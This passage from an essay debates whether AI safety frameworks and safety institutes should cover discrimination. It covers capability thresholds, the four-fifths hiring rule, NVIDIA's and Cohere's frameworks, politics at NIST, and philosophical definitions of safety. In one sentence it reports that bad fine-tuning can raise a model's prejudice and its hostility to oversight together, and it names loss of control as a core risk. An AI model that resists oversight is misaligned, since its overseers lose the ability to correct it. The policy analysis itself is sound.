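1. The company describes a dangerous capability, such as being able to give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon.
2. It tests new models to see whether they have reached that level, called a capability threshold.
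3. If a model has reached it, the company must add safeguards, or delay development or release until it has them.

According to Silva, these frameworks share a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination. A company could find that its model systematically disadvantages Black people in housing or employment and have no duty under its framework to respond. It might still act under its ordinary product policies or because the law requires it to.

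Bias is left out partly because of how capability thresholds work. A model too weak to help with a biological weapon poses little danger of that kind, so it makes sense to require safeguards only once a model can help. Discrimination has no such threshold, since even GPT-2 showed covert racial stereotypes.

A company could instead set a threshold for unequal results. In 1978, American employment regulators adopted a rule of thumb that treats a selection method as suspect if one group's success rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. Suppose a model recommends interviews for 50 per cent of one group and 38 per cent of another. The ratio is 0.76, so the model fails. If a less selective employer uses the same model and it recommends 92 and 80 per cent, the ratio is 0.87 and the model passes, although the gap is still 12 percentage points.

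Developers could set a threshold for discrimination even though they may not know how employers will use their models. The harm from cyberattacks also depends on who uses the model and against whom, and developers handle that uncertainty by testing difficult but realistic scenarios. They could do the same for hiring.

Silva identifies two exceptions, NVIDIA and Cohere. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" in its framework and requires an independent AI ethics committee to review this risk if it arises. Cohere, which sells models mainly to businesses, covers harm from "ordinary, non-malicious use", including discriminatory outcomes. Its customers may use models to make decisions about staff and clients, which could explain why Cohere looks beyond deliberate misuse.

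NVIDIA's word "unlawful" has the same weakness that CDT Europe criticised in the EU code, and a mandatory review is weaker than a duty to withhold the model. But the two frameworks show that a company can include discrimination and still keep its rules on more extreme risks.

### The case for a narrow remit

A small organisation that tries to study every harm from AI may study none of them well. The argument for specialising is strongest for loss of control and biological weapons, where one failure could be irreversible. By contrast, an employer can, at least in principle, withdraw a biased hiring tool and compensate the people it rejected. Governments also have classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that outside researchers lack, while universities and charities can investigate much of the discrimination caused by AI themselves.

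Differences in expertise support the same conclusion, because a specialist in attacking models would not necessarily know how to interview people who had lost their welfare benefits because of a model. Of the safety papers that Silva classified, 93.8 per cent used automated measurements, 1.1 per cent studied people and 0.4 per cent audited a system. Among papers that named Black or African-diaspora communities, 21 per cent used evidence from participants and 14 per cent used evidence from audits.

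A third reason, drawn from Kyle's argument about scientists and politicians, is that a body that rules on bias will make political enemies. Events in the United States give this some support. NIST dropped fairness from its agreement with researchers soon after the presidency changed hands, while the chemical and biological security group survived in some form, though NIST had to restart it. If the British institute had become known for its views on race, a future government might have closed it, ending its work on weapons too.

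### The case against

Scientists can measure bias without settling what a just society looks like or what a company should do about historical disadvantage. Karvonen and Marks, for example, changed only the name on a résumé and checked whether a model's decisions changed. An institute could publish such measurements and leave the remedy to ministers. It already does something similar with weapons, where scientists can measure how much help a model gives but not how much risk the public should accept.

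Leaving bias out of safety has also done little to protect safety work from political opposition. NIST removed "AI safety" from its list of skills at the same time as "AI fairness", and Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety, as Meyer reports. A government that objects to cautious rules can turn against work on loss of control even if the people doing it never mention race. Excluding bias may therefore lose the support of civil rights groups without giving safety work much protection.

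The most practical objection to leaving bias out of safety is that methods meant for safety can cause discrimination, as with the reward models that marked down African American English. A safety institute that tests how developers train their models has the access and tools to find this harm, but could miss it if its remit excludes prejudice. It could also miss a warning sign of control problems, since bad fine-tuning can increase prejudice and hostility to oversight together.

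The institute could keep most of its staff on weapons and control and still run a standard set of bias tests on each model it receives, then pass the results to a body with the expertise to interpret them. This would cost far less than building a second institute with the same access to unreleased models.

### Does "safety" include bias?

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, a view they call the Safety Conception. Biased systems harm people, so this definition includes work on bias, even if the harm could never become catastrophic.

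They contrast this with the Catastrophic Conception, the view that the field is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. As an example, they quote MIRI's argument that a system whose goals don't fully capture people's objectives will probably have incentives that "catastrophically conflict with what we actually want".

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition of safety would be best to adopt, so evidence that many researchers use the word more narrowly would not refute them. They want people to judge each attempt to prevent harm on its merits. A definition that excludes bias rules out a test for discrimination without anyone having to show that it would do less good than another test for hacking.

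Whether "safety" includes bias matters because duties often depend on how the word is defined. A company's promise to delay an unsafe model applies to a discriminatory model only if "unsafe" includes discriminatory.

The best reply is that defining the field doesn't determine what a particular organisation should do. If safety means preventing every harm from AI, those harms also include fraud, breaches of privacy and bad medical advice, and an institute with a few hundred staff would still have to choose among them. It might choose weapons and loss of control because failures there are hardest to reverse, or because it has access that nobody else has. It could do this and still accept that bias is a safety problem.

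Harding and Kirk-Giannini could accept this division of labour, because it rests on the merits of the work rather than on a definition. But patients turned away by a heart hospital can go to other hospitals. To justify a narrower remit in the same way, the British government would need a body that could test the leading models for discrimination, and a company would need a rule for what happens when its model fails such a test.
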